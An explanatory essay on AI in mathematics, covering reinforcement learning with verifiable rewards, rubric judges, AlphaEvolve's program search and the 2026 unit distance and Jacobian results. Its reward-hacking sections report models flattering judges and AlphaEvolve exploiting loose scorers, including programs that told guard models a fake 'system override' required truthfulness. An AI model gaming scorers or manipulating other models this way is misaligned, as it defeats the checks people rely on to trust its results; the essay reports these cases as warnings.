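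Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with trained models and then overtook them as the number of attempts per problem increased. The tests covered mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts at each. In one experiment, 450 steps of GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one trained model solved 19, all among the 23 that its base model solved.

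Lucky guesses are a concern with so many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed problems whose answers a model could guess without reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had reached the right answer on six problems that they could judge clearly, and on five of those it had at least one sound solution. Guessing therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

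Other evidence suggests that training often brings out existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model seemed to have learned to solve through training. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and it was right about 24% of the time on a single random attempt. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) discusses a result in which random or incorrect rewards improved the mathematics scores of one family of models. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability.

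One reply is that the training runs in such studies were too short. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that ProRL, a 2025 project, argued that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* provides some independent support. In that study, early training mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, but a further 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient marking.

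Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested both sides' claims, including ProRL's model. One problem with earlier comparisons was the limit on answer length, because base models tend to ramble and an answer that is cut off counts as wrong. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 31% of one base model's answers were cut off, compared with 12% for a trained version called DeepScaleR. Changing the limit could make one model appear to overtake the other, or hide that it had. Yang tested nine public models at the usual limits, and only one showed a statistically supported overtaking, and only narrowly.

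Yang then ran a fairer test on 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set, with 128 attempts at each problem and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table shows how many problems each trained model solved that its base model never did, and how many it no longer solved. The numbers of newly solved problems were calculated from Yang's other figures.

| Trained model | Change in first-attempt accuracy | Newly solved | No longer solved |
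|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (1.5 billion parameters) | +7.6 points | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL (1.5 billion) | +11.4 points | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason (7 billion) | +5.3 points | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | +3.7 points | 21 | 22 |

After training, every model solved some new problems but failed some it had solved before. The two smaller models had a statistically clear net loss, while the larger ones had no clear loss. This is evidence against a general rule that RLVR narrows what a model can do, but it gives little support to ProRL's claim, at least in competition mathematics. ProRL's training covered a wider range of subjects, and its gains may have been larger in other subjects.

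Training can make a model lose problems it could sometimes solve before. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On lost problems, the trained models usually kept repeating one wrong answer. Even when Yang gave ProRL's model nearly all of a correct solution to some of these problems (the first 4,096 tokens), it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

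Yang also trained four versions of a small model with GRPO and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each. Training raised one version's first-attempt accuracy by 23 points. The base model overtook all four versions after roughly 200 attempts, though its lead was statistically clear over only one. At 4,096 attempts, it solved 10 to 17 more of the 3,000 problems than the trained versions did. For most practical purposes, a large gain in reliability would outweigh a loss of that size.

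The case for new abilities is perhaps stronger on tasks with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can build new solutions by improving smaller steps that a model can already manage. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task about 35% of the time, so in practice it has gained a new ability without learning any new step.

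Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for this effect in models that search for information. Some of their questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence. Zhai and colleagues say the expansion is specific to sequential searches, but the trained model also gained five and lost one on questions that needed two independent searches.

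Training a model on solutions from another source seems to be a more dependable way to expand the range of math problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. In Yang's experiment, a version that imitated reference solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout, although its first-attempt accuracy rose by only 12 points. Cai and colleagues' gains also depended on a teacher. But in Zhai and colleagues' experiment, imitation reduced the number of sequential questions solved from 77 to 73.

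The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so any test must set a practical limit on attempts. If training moves a problem from 1 success in a million attempts to 1 in 2, it seems reasonable to call that a new ability, even though the base model's chance was never zero. These experiments would count that problem as newly solved, but most of them could not measure the size of the change, because a few hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a 1 in a million chance from 1 in 10,000. They also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. They are reasonable evidence that short RLVR runs on small models mainly improve reliability, but much weaker evidence about what the largest training runs can do.

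### What the reward leaves out

Even if RLVR adds new abilities, they are abilities to answer questions. The reward doesn't make the model more likely to ask important ones, because DeepSeek chose R1-Zero's questions and GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same question. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73, whether the question is a routine exercise or an important unsolved problem.

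RLVR can still train the two lower levels of goal-proposing, which are choosing steps and choosing subproblems, because it rewards those choices when the final answer is correct. It doesn't reward posing a new problem unless developers make the problem itself the output and find a way to score it, as they have tried to do with models that write their own training tasks.

The reward also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, so a correct answer reached through a faulty argument gets full credit. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers was not enough to ensure that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, or that a reader could work out the answer from that reasoning. This matters little for an exam with numerical answers, but in much of research people want the argument.

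### Reward hacking

A checker usually measures a stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking means scoring well on the checker without achieving what it was meant to measure. For example, a program could recognise the inputs in a test suite and print stored answers without solving the general problem.

In a plain search, a faulty checker accepts wrong answers at a roughly constant rate. Training raises that rate, because each wrong answer that passes gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely. If a trick is easier to find than a real solution, the model will probably find the trick first and then get better at it.

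DeepSeek used fixed rules to check R1-Zero's answers partly because Guo and colleagues had found that using a model to score answers often leads to reward hacking in long training runs. Fixed rules can't be used to judge whether an essay is good, so they needed a scoring model for R1's general training. They trained it on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and kept the two groups similar in length so that it wouldn't learn to prefer long answers. They used its scores only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

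### Rubrics and model judges

Many developers now use rubrics to train language models on tasks that have no exact checker, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as a standard method. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, and a language model scores each answer against it. One criterion for a medical question might be that the answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the approach to Constitutional AI, an earlier method that used one fixed set of principles for every task.

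Rubrics make the judge's task more specific, but the judge can still be wrong in predictable ways. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models its score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The bias might favour long answers, flattery, or claims that the answer is correct. Random noise tends to cancel out over many answers, but a bias shifts scores in the same direction every time. Reward hacking happens when training increases the bias term instead of the true quality.

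GRPO can magnify a small bias in the judge. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the judge scores six at 0.70 and the two that contain self-praise at 0.71. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, those two get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they were the only two correct answers to a math problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites a real case in which models learned to fool the judge by adding long evaluations of their own work.

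This is a serious obstacle to training models to propose good research questions. People could write a rubric that scores questions on originality, precision and importance, but a model might learn to write questions that only sound important. People can catch a judge's mistake about a mathematics answer as soon as they check the answer, but a mistake about a question's importance could go unnoticed for years.

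Researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that simulates hacking before training, then repairs the rubric to catch the faults this exposes. *Rubric Dropout* instead removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a model can't rely on satisfying the same criteria each time. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best.

The experiments in *Rubric Dropout* used medical and scientific questions. One judge provided the rewards, and a stronger "gold" judge graded the answers separately. Under ordinary rubric training, the model learned to earn higher rewards without writing better answers. Dropout reduced this problem, according to the gold judge's grades. But the gold judge was also a language model, so the experiments could miss any trick that fooled both judges.

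## AlphaEvolve: searching for programs that raise a score

In RLVR, each success changes the model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, also depends on an automatic checker, but it leaves its language models unchanged and stores its successes as computer programs. The models write new programs by editing the best ones so far.

### The loop

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes how a user sets up a run. The user explains the problem in words and supplies two programs. The first is a starting program, typically simple and unoptimised, and the second is a scorer that gives any proposed solution a number. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps.

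1. It picks some of the better programs from its collection and puts them in a prompt, along with the problem description and any expert advice.
2. A language model edits the code to make new programs.
3. The scorer runs each new program and scores the result.
4. High-scoring programs join the collection, and the next round draws on them.

If the collection kept only the highest scorers, it could fill up with near copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two techniques that keep it varied. An island model lets several groups of programs develop mostly apart. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind. A 20-line program that scores 90 can then stay in the collection with a 200-line program that scores 95, and a later edit to the shorter one may score higher than both.

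AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, using millions of samples from small language models, and it didn't benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language, improve several scores at once and use scorers that run for hours. It needs only thousands of samples and benefits from stronger models. Much of the progress since FunSearch therefore seems to have come from making each attempt more likely to be useful, rather than from making more attempts.

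The system still does a lot of brute-force search, mostly inside the programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) usually ran AlphaEvolve in "search mode", where each program is a search method that has a fixed time (say, 100 seconds) to improve on the best solution found so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to a search through millions of candidates that takes little compute. They also used a "generalizer mode", in which a program must construct a solution for a problem of any size, and the scorer tests it on many sizes.

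### Matrix multiplication and data centres

The ordinary way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a method for complex-valued matrices that needs only 48. The reduction compounds when a computer repeatedly splits a large matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns takes five levels of splitting, so the new method uses 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer.

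AlphaEvolve also found a rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The system sped up an important calculation in the Gemini language models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. Engineers can measure savings like these directly, so the goals were fairly easy to turn into scores.

### The study of 67 problems

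Georgiev and Gómez-Serrano worked with Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner to try AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

| Result against the best known | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improved on it | 23 | 34% |
| Matched it | 36 | 54% |
| Fell short | 8 | 12% |

These shares are hard to interpret as success rates. The mathematicians could turn most of the problems into a numerical score, so the sample favours the method. But some problems already had a proven best answer, so no improvement was possible. In a few classical cases the language model named the right function within a couple of attempts, probably because it recognised the problem.

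The improvements were mostly small. The kissing number problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one, and AlphaEvolve raised the best known figure in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. On a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, it raised a lower bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584. Mathematicians soon raised that bound to 1.1731 with methods closer to those used before AlphaEvolve.

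Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team, who were not experts in many of these areas, got comparable results in a day or two. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but were missed because nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. Their judgement applies to this kind of search, and other AI systems have since settled famous conjectures.

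### A worked problem: rulers with few marks

Imagine a ruler with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6. Each whole-number length from 1 to 6 is the distance between some pair of marks. Mathematicians call such a set of marks a difference basis, and they want to cover the lengths from 1 to n with as few marks as possible. The score is

(number of marks)² / n,

and lower is better. The small ruler scores 16/6, or about 2.67. The number of marks is squared because k marks make k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the longest possible range grows roughly with k². No ruler can score 2 or less, since there would not be enough pairs, and a harder argument shows that the score can never fall below about 2.434.

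Before the study, the best known ruler had 128 marks and covered every length up to 6,166, for a score of 2.6571. Checking it takes only 8,128 subtractions, one for each pair of marks. Finding a better one means choosing both n and the marks.

AlphaEvolve couldn't beat 2.6571 until the mathematicians gave it code that generates Singer difference sets, which solve a similar problem on a circle without repeating any distance. For example, on a clock face with seven hours, the marks 0, 1 and 3 produce every clockwise distance from 1 to 6 exactly once. With this code, AlphaEvolve reached 2.6390. For long rulers, that means about 0.3% fewer marks, and it closes about 8% of the gap between the old record and the proven limit.

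### How hints changed the results

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. Some of their comparisons show how much one piece of advice could change the results.

In the Erdős discrepancy problem, the goal is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s whose running total stays between −2 and 2, whether you add up every term, every second term, every third term, and so on. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. Without guidance, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before progress slowed. In a new run, the mathematicians advised it to try sequences that are roughly multiplicative, where, for example, the term at position 6 is the product of the terms at positions 2 and 3. It then reached 380 in the same amount of time.

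Another hint gave only a target. The task was to build a Nikodym set, a certain kind of subset of a finite plane with q² points, while leaving out as many points as possible. At first AlphaEvolve left out around q log q points. The mathematicians then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, and it immediately found much better constructions, eventually reaching that size. If q is about 10,000 and we ignore constant factors, this is the difference between some 90,000 points and a million. The hint may have helped the model recall a known construction, or it may have stopped the search from settling for a weaker type of solution. In either case, people supplied the valuable information that a more ambitious goal was achievable.

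Advice also helped with a problem nobody had solved. Earlier researchers had placed 110 points on a 64×64 grid so that no three formed an isosceles triangle. They suspected that an arrangement of 112 was possible but failed to find one in many months of trying. The mathematicians told AlphaEvolve that the best arrangement was probably close to symmetric, with most points near the edge. It found an arrangement of 112 points after a few days.

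### Exploiting loose scorers

Reward hacking doesn't require training the model. If a program gets a high score by exploiting a fault in the scorer, AlphaEvolve adds it to its collection, and later edits can exploit the fault further. In a blog post reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, Tao wrote that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the scoring code.

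The first problem the team tried involved the area under a curve, which their scorer could only approximate. AlphaEvolve kept finding highly irregular curves that got impossibly high scores because the approximation was inaccurate for them.

A second case concerned the smallest possible share of triangles (three nodes all linked to each other) in a network, for each possible density of links. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and each gave one point on a chart. The scorer joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass through values that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. The mathematicians replaced the straight lines with a bound that holds for every network,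 and the search then converged on the right curve.

They noticed the fault because AlphaEvolve had beaten an answer already proven optimal. On an open problem, a small false improvement could look like a discovery. For most of the study's records, AlphaEvolve returns a definite object, such as a list of marks on a ruler, so anyone can check for this kind of error with a slower and stricter program.

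Sometimes the scorer was sound but covered only part of what the mathematicians had asked for. They gave AlphaEvolve a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and asked for a method that worked on grids of every size, but they scored it only on perfect-square sizes. It found optimal tilings for all perfect squares but performed inconsistently on other sizes.

The oddest exploit came from a logic puzzle. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that questioned three guards and then opened one of three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always lied, one always told the truth, and the third was truthful only about Door A. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because its convoluted questions confused the guards. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve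 then wrote a comment proposing to "attack the framework of the simulation itself", and its later programs told the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth. The final version won $110 every time. This is a warning about using language models to score open-ended work, since the search learned to manipulate the models when legitimate strategies stopped raising the score.

### Successors and wider use

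Other groups have since built similar systems, some of them open source. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 test problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a system based on OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, to look for grids that contain as many 1s as possible while avoiding certain patterns. The paper contrasts this approach with TTT-Discover, which retrains the language model on the problem at hand and so is closer to RLVR.

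*ImprovEvolve* (2026) changes what people ask the model to write by building in basin-hopping, a standard technique that repeatedly disturbs a solution and then improves it. With light human adjustments, *ImprovEvolve* matches or exceeds specialised optimisation software. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compares evolutionary search with a search that forms a hypothesis, tests it and uses the diagnosis to choose the next step. Evolutionary search is easier to run on many machines at once, because each step of the hypothesis-driven search depends on the one before.

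AlphaEvolve is now used well beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a 30% reduction in one kind of error in reading DNA. On a problem about running electricity grids, the system helped a model find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025). Customers still have to define success themselves, and Google Cloud tells them to establish a scoring function before they start to optimise.

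### Where the goals came from

In the 67-problem study, people supplied:

- the problems, nearly all of which mathematicians had already posed
- the scorers, and the repairs when AlphaEvolve exploited them
- the form a solution should take, such as a list of points or a step function
- the starting programs and most of the expert advice
- the decision about when to stop, and much of the work of interpreting the results.

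AlphaEvolve supplied the search methods and the solutions. An AI literature-search tool suggested the ruler problem, but it chose from questions that people had already published.

The mathematicians usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. That time may understate their contribution, because goals often changed after the first version. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Working out what to ask for can be much of the difficulty of a research problem, and here people did most of that work.

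One could reply that AlphaEvolve sets many smaller goals for itself. Because its search keeps a varied collection of programs, it might find its own stepping stones, of the kind Lehman and Stanley describe, even though people chose the final goal. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) makes the related argument that people rarely discover an algorithm in one step, and that the collection lets each improvement build on earlier ones.

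There is good evidence for a modest version of this. The matrix multiplication result took 15 successive changes to an optimisation procedure. On another problem, about how closely a certain kind of function can resemble a flat block, a quick run raised the best known bound from 0.889 to 0.896. In a longer run, AlphaEvolve found a better class of search methods, then combined them with further tricks to reach 0.961. Georgiev and colleagues also found that using only the strongest language models sometimes worked less well than mixing in cheaper ones, perhaps because those added variety.

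But a stepping stone generally has to score well, or differ in some feature the system tracks, to stay in the collection. A program that would lead to a good one only after ten more changes may look like any other bad program. The discrepancy and ruler problems suggest that this is a limit in practice, since the unaided search had not found the multiplicative sequences or the Singer sets that helped it so much. People also had to design some scorers to give credit for partial progress. When the team looked for seven equal cylinders that all touch one another, they scored the gaps between cylinders rather than the number of touching pairs. This made the search faster and more successful because the score improved as a gap narrowed.

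A varied collection of programs isn't always necessary, either. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a system that keeps only the best program found so far, and it broke ten circle-packing records for $28. Its starting program already contained a capable optimisation method, so people had arguably supplied some of the stepping stones.

On the four levels of goal-proposing, AlphaEvolve clearly chooses its own next steps, and it comes close to choosing subproblems when it writes intermediate programs. It doesn't pose new problems, although its results can lead people to do so. In one experiment, the team used it to check what they believed was the complete answer to a question about polynomials. The results showed that they had overlooked something, and the team then proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

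In October 2025, another group of mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for pairs of permutations with a large value of a quantity called the d-invariant. It returned about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the group, noticed that the program became much shorter when the number of items was a power of two. By studying those cases, the group found enormous hypercubes, or higher-dimensional cubes, in a structure that mathematicians had studied for decades. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine. The scorer didn't measure hypercubes, so people had to read the code to find them and recognize that they mattered.

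## The unit distance, Jacobian and Riemann results of 2026

AlphaEvolve needs a scorer that rewards small improvements, and most famous conjectures have no such scorer. A proof with a gap doesn't earn partial credit, and a mathematician can work for years without any sign of progress. But in 2026 general-purpose language models settled several such conjectures by writing mathematical arguments, which people or proof-checking programs then checked.

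### Erdős's unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs. A square grid does better because one distance can occur in many directions. In a grid with spacing 1, a point well inside the grid has 8 neighbours at distance √5, reached by steps such as 1 across and 2 up, or 2 across and 1 down. It has 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and 32 at distance √1105. Shrinking the grid until the chosen distance equals one unit turns every pair at that distance into a unit pair.

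Bigger grids allow more neighbours per point, but the number grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, since Erdős's grids contain about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit pairs, for some constant c. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every δ > 0, the number of unit pairs stays below n^(1 + δ) once n is large enough.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture. It showed that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs exactly one unit apart. The counterexample keeps Erdős's arithmetic idea but takes its points from more elaborate number systems than the whole-number grid. These systems, which number theorists had studied for other reasons, contain many more steps of length exactly one for the same number of points.

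Someone has to follow the argument to check this result, because the counterexample is an infinite family of point sets and nobody can count the pairs in all of them. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. People also rewrote the model's proof to make it clearer. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom OpenAI asked for comment, wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that standard.

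Much less is public about the effort. OpenAI reportedly used a general language model that it had not built for this problem, and the model reportedly worked without human help. In *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the writer Erik Hoel asks what those reports leave out.

### Hoel's missing controls

Hoel accepts that the result is historic but objects to the inference that OpenAI's new model must be much more capable than its predecessors. To support that inference, OpenAI would have to show that earlier models fail on the same problem. Otherwise, the company might have tried its model on a great many open problems until it solved one. The problem might also be unusually easy for a machine, or OpenAI might have become better at prompting.

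Some evidence supported this view. The mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on public sale, to reproduce the disproof. Hoel read the transcript and found only a few hints. Ma told the model that a disproof existed, asked it for some profound ideas and then asked it to develop one. Hoel compares the new model to Dumbo, the cartoon elephant who could fly all along but believed he needed a magic feather. The feather stands for being told that the problem has a solution.

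Knowing that the conjecture is false, even without a method for disproving it, may help more than Hoel allows. Most people who worked on the problem trusted Erdős and looked for a proof. Someone who knows the conjecture is false can skip that search and has a reason to keep trying to disprove it when an idea fails. Similarly, AlphaEvolve got much better results on Nikodym sets when people told it what size was achievable, without telling it how to reach that size.

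Hoel also asked why, if public models were so close, many more problems weren't being solved. More solutions soon followed, with OpenAI announcing solutions to ten major problems in early August and releasing 377 results in October. Fortnow reported that the October system solved under 10% of the problems it received, which at least shows how often it failed. Without controls, though, it's still unclear how much of the progress came from better models and how much from being the first to make a serious attempt on neglected problems.

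### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map takes a point (x, y, z) to a new point whose three coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume around each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, then points that are far apart can't land in the same place either, and a second polynomial map undoes the first.

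On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced that this was false. The whole announcement of the news, which Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes as its title, was about as casual as it could be. Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and the model Claude Fable 5 with work that led to this map:

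F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second and third, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the rest of the calculation is arithmetic with fractions.

| Point | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
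| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

It remains to check that the determinant is −2 everywhere. A symmetry shortens the work. If you multiply x by a non-zero number λ, divide y by λ and divide z by λ², then F₁ shrinks by a factor of λ², F₂ shrinks by λ and F₃ grows by λ. Volumes change by the same factor before and after the map, so the determinant is the same at both points. Any point with x ≠ 0 can be moved to x = 1 in this way, which leaves only two cases. When x = 0, the table of derivatives, with one row for each of F₁, F₂ and F₃, is

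(3yz + 7y³, 8y, 1)

(3z + 12y², 1, 0)

(2, 0, 0)

and its determinant is 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2, whatever y and z are. When x = 1 the expansion is longer, but every term containing y or z cancels and −2 is left again.

Computer checks confirmed all of this within hours. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026), and others checked it in Lean on the same day. The map disproves the conjecture in three dimensions and therefore in all higher ones. The two-dimensional case is still open.

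### Whether blind search could have found the map

The counterexample fits in three lines and anyone can check it, but Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, why a computer is highly unlikely to find such a map by brute force. The polynomials have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have degree as high as 18. A general polynomial of that degree in three variables has about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. A system with so many more equations than unknowns usually has no solution, and Tao writes that the map looks like "a massive miracle".

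The search space was also too large to find the map by brute force in the narrow sense of trying candidates without guidance. Once expanded, the map has only whole-number coefficients from −3 to 12, and there are more than 10^433 ways to choose 360 coefficients from that range.

But finding the map is much less surprising once the search is restricted to maps with the right symmetry. Only 26 coefficients are then free, and only 36 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish. There are still more equations than unknowns, but the search is far less hopeless. This suggests that most of the difficulty lay in choosing where to look, though it doesn't establish how Fable found the map.

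After the announcement, mathematicians found a geometric explanation that makes the map look even less like a lucky guess. Take a linear expression in two variables s and t, such as s − t/2, and multiply it by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, so you can split it into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways. For example,

s²t − t³/4 = t (s − t/2)(s + t/2).

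Each of the three points in the table corresponds to choosing a different one of these factors as the linear part. Multiplying one part by a number and dividing the other by it leaves the product unchanged, so the construction also needs a rule that fixes the scale. Under Tao's rule, the three linear parts are t, s − t/2 and −(s + t/2), and their coefficients of s (0, 1 and −1) are the values of x at the three points. Multiplication therefore sends three distant pairs to the same product, but it sends nearby pairs to different products as long as the linear and quadratic parts share no root. This is because a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly, so you can still tell which root came from which part.

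This construction starts with too many dimensions. Tao cuts it down to three by fixing one number that depends on both parts and by considering only certain cubics. With the right choice of cubics, the remaining pairs match ordinary three-dimensional space exactly, under a polynomial change of coordinates. Tao can verify this step by calculation but doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

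The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was less surprised. He said the result didn't change his view of AI, because he would expect AI to find a short counterexample that people had missed only because searching is tedious. In *Brute intelligence*, Benn Stancil quotes both reactions and proposes the term "brute intelligence", which roughly covers them. He compares ordinary brute force to a million monkeys at typewriters, and brute intelligence to a million scientists in a million laboratories, each making educated guesses, testing them and adjusting.

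Stancil's main example is a conjecture that the mathematician Dmitry Rybin disproved with ChatGPT in the same week as the Jacobian result. Rybin began by telling the model to "do a breakthrough", then sent three more messages that essentially told it to keep searching until it had a complete counterexample. He knew which conjecture to attack and could evaluate the answer, but gave the model hardly any mathematical help.

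Stancil's term describes brute force in the broad sense. On that reading, Tao and Blumberg don't contradict each other, because Tao rules out a search without any knowledge of algebra, while Blumberg describes a patient search guided by a lot of knowledge. In the earlier arithmetic, knowledge raised the chance p that one attempt succeeds, and persistence supplied the number of attempts N. Without a count of the ideas Fable tried and rejected, nobody can say how much each contributed. By Stancil's account, it took Alpöge a weekend, so N must have been far smaller than a blind search would need.

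### Gowers on counterexamples

The unit distance and Jacobian results were both disproofs, as were many of the results that followed. OpenAI's ten results in August included the first example of a non-sofic group, an object in the mathematics of symmetry that many people had looked for. Another result concerned networks in which every two nodes are joined by a link in one of k colours, and no three nodes are joined by links of a single colour. The model proved that the maximum size of such a network grows faster than exponentially with k. A few days later, Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, asked whether language models are simply best at finding counterexamples.

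He thought the evidence was suggestive but not decisive. Models could also prove difficult statements, though almost all the most famous problems they had solved by then were settled by counterexamples. To turn this into a real theory, someone would need to define what counts as a counterexample and explain why models should be good at finding them.

Gowers thinks that whether a result counts as a counterexample has to depend on which part of its statement takes the real work to prove. The obvious definition, an object that breaks a claim about all objects of its kind, is too broad. His example is Vinogradov's theorem that every odd number beyond some point N is a sum of three primes. Formally, Vinogradov found an N that breaks the opposite claim, that every N has a larger odd number that is not such a sum. But nobody would call his theorem a counterexample, because he didn't search for a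 special N. He took an arbitrary large odd number and worked out how to write it as a sum of three primes, and N came out at the end almost as an afterthought.

By that standard, the Jacobian map is a clear case, since almost all the work was in finding it. The unit distance result is a less clear one. The model constructed point sets, but it also had to prove that they contain enough pairs of points at unit distance at every size. So if models are better at counterexamples, ease of checking can't be the only reason.

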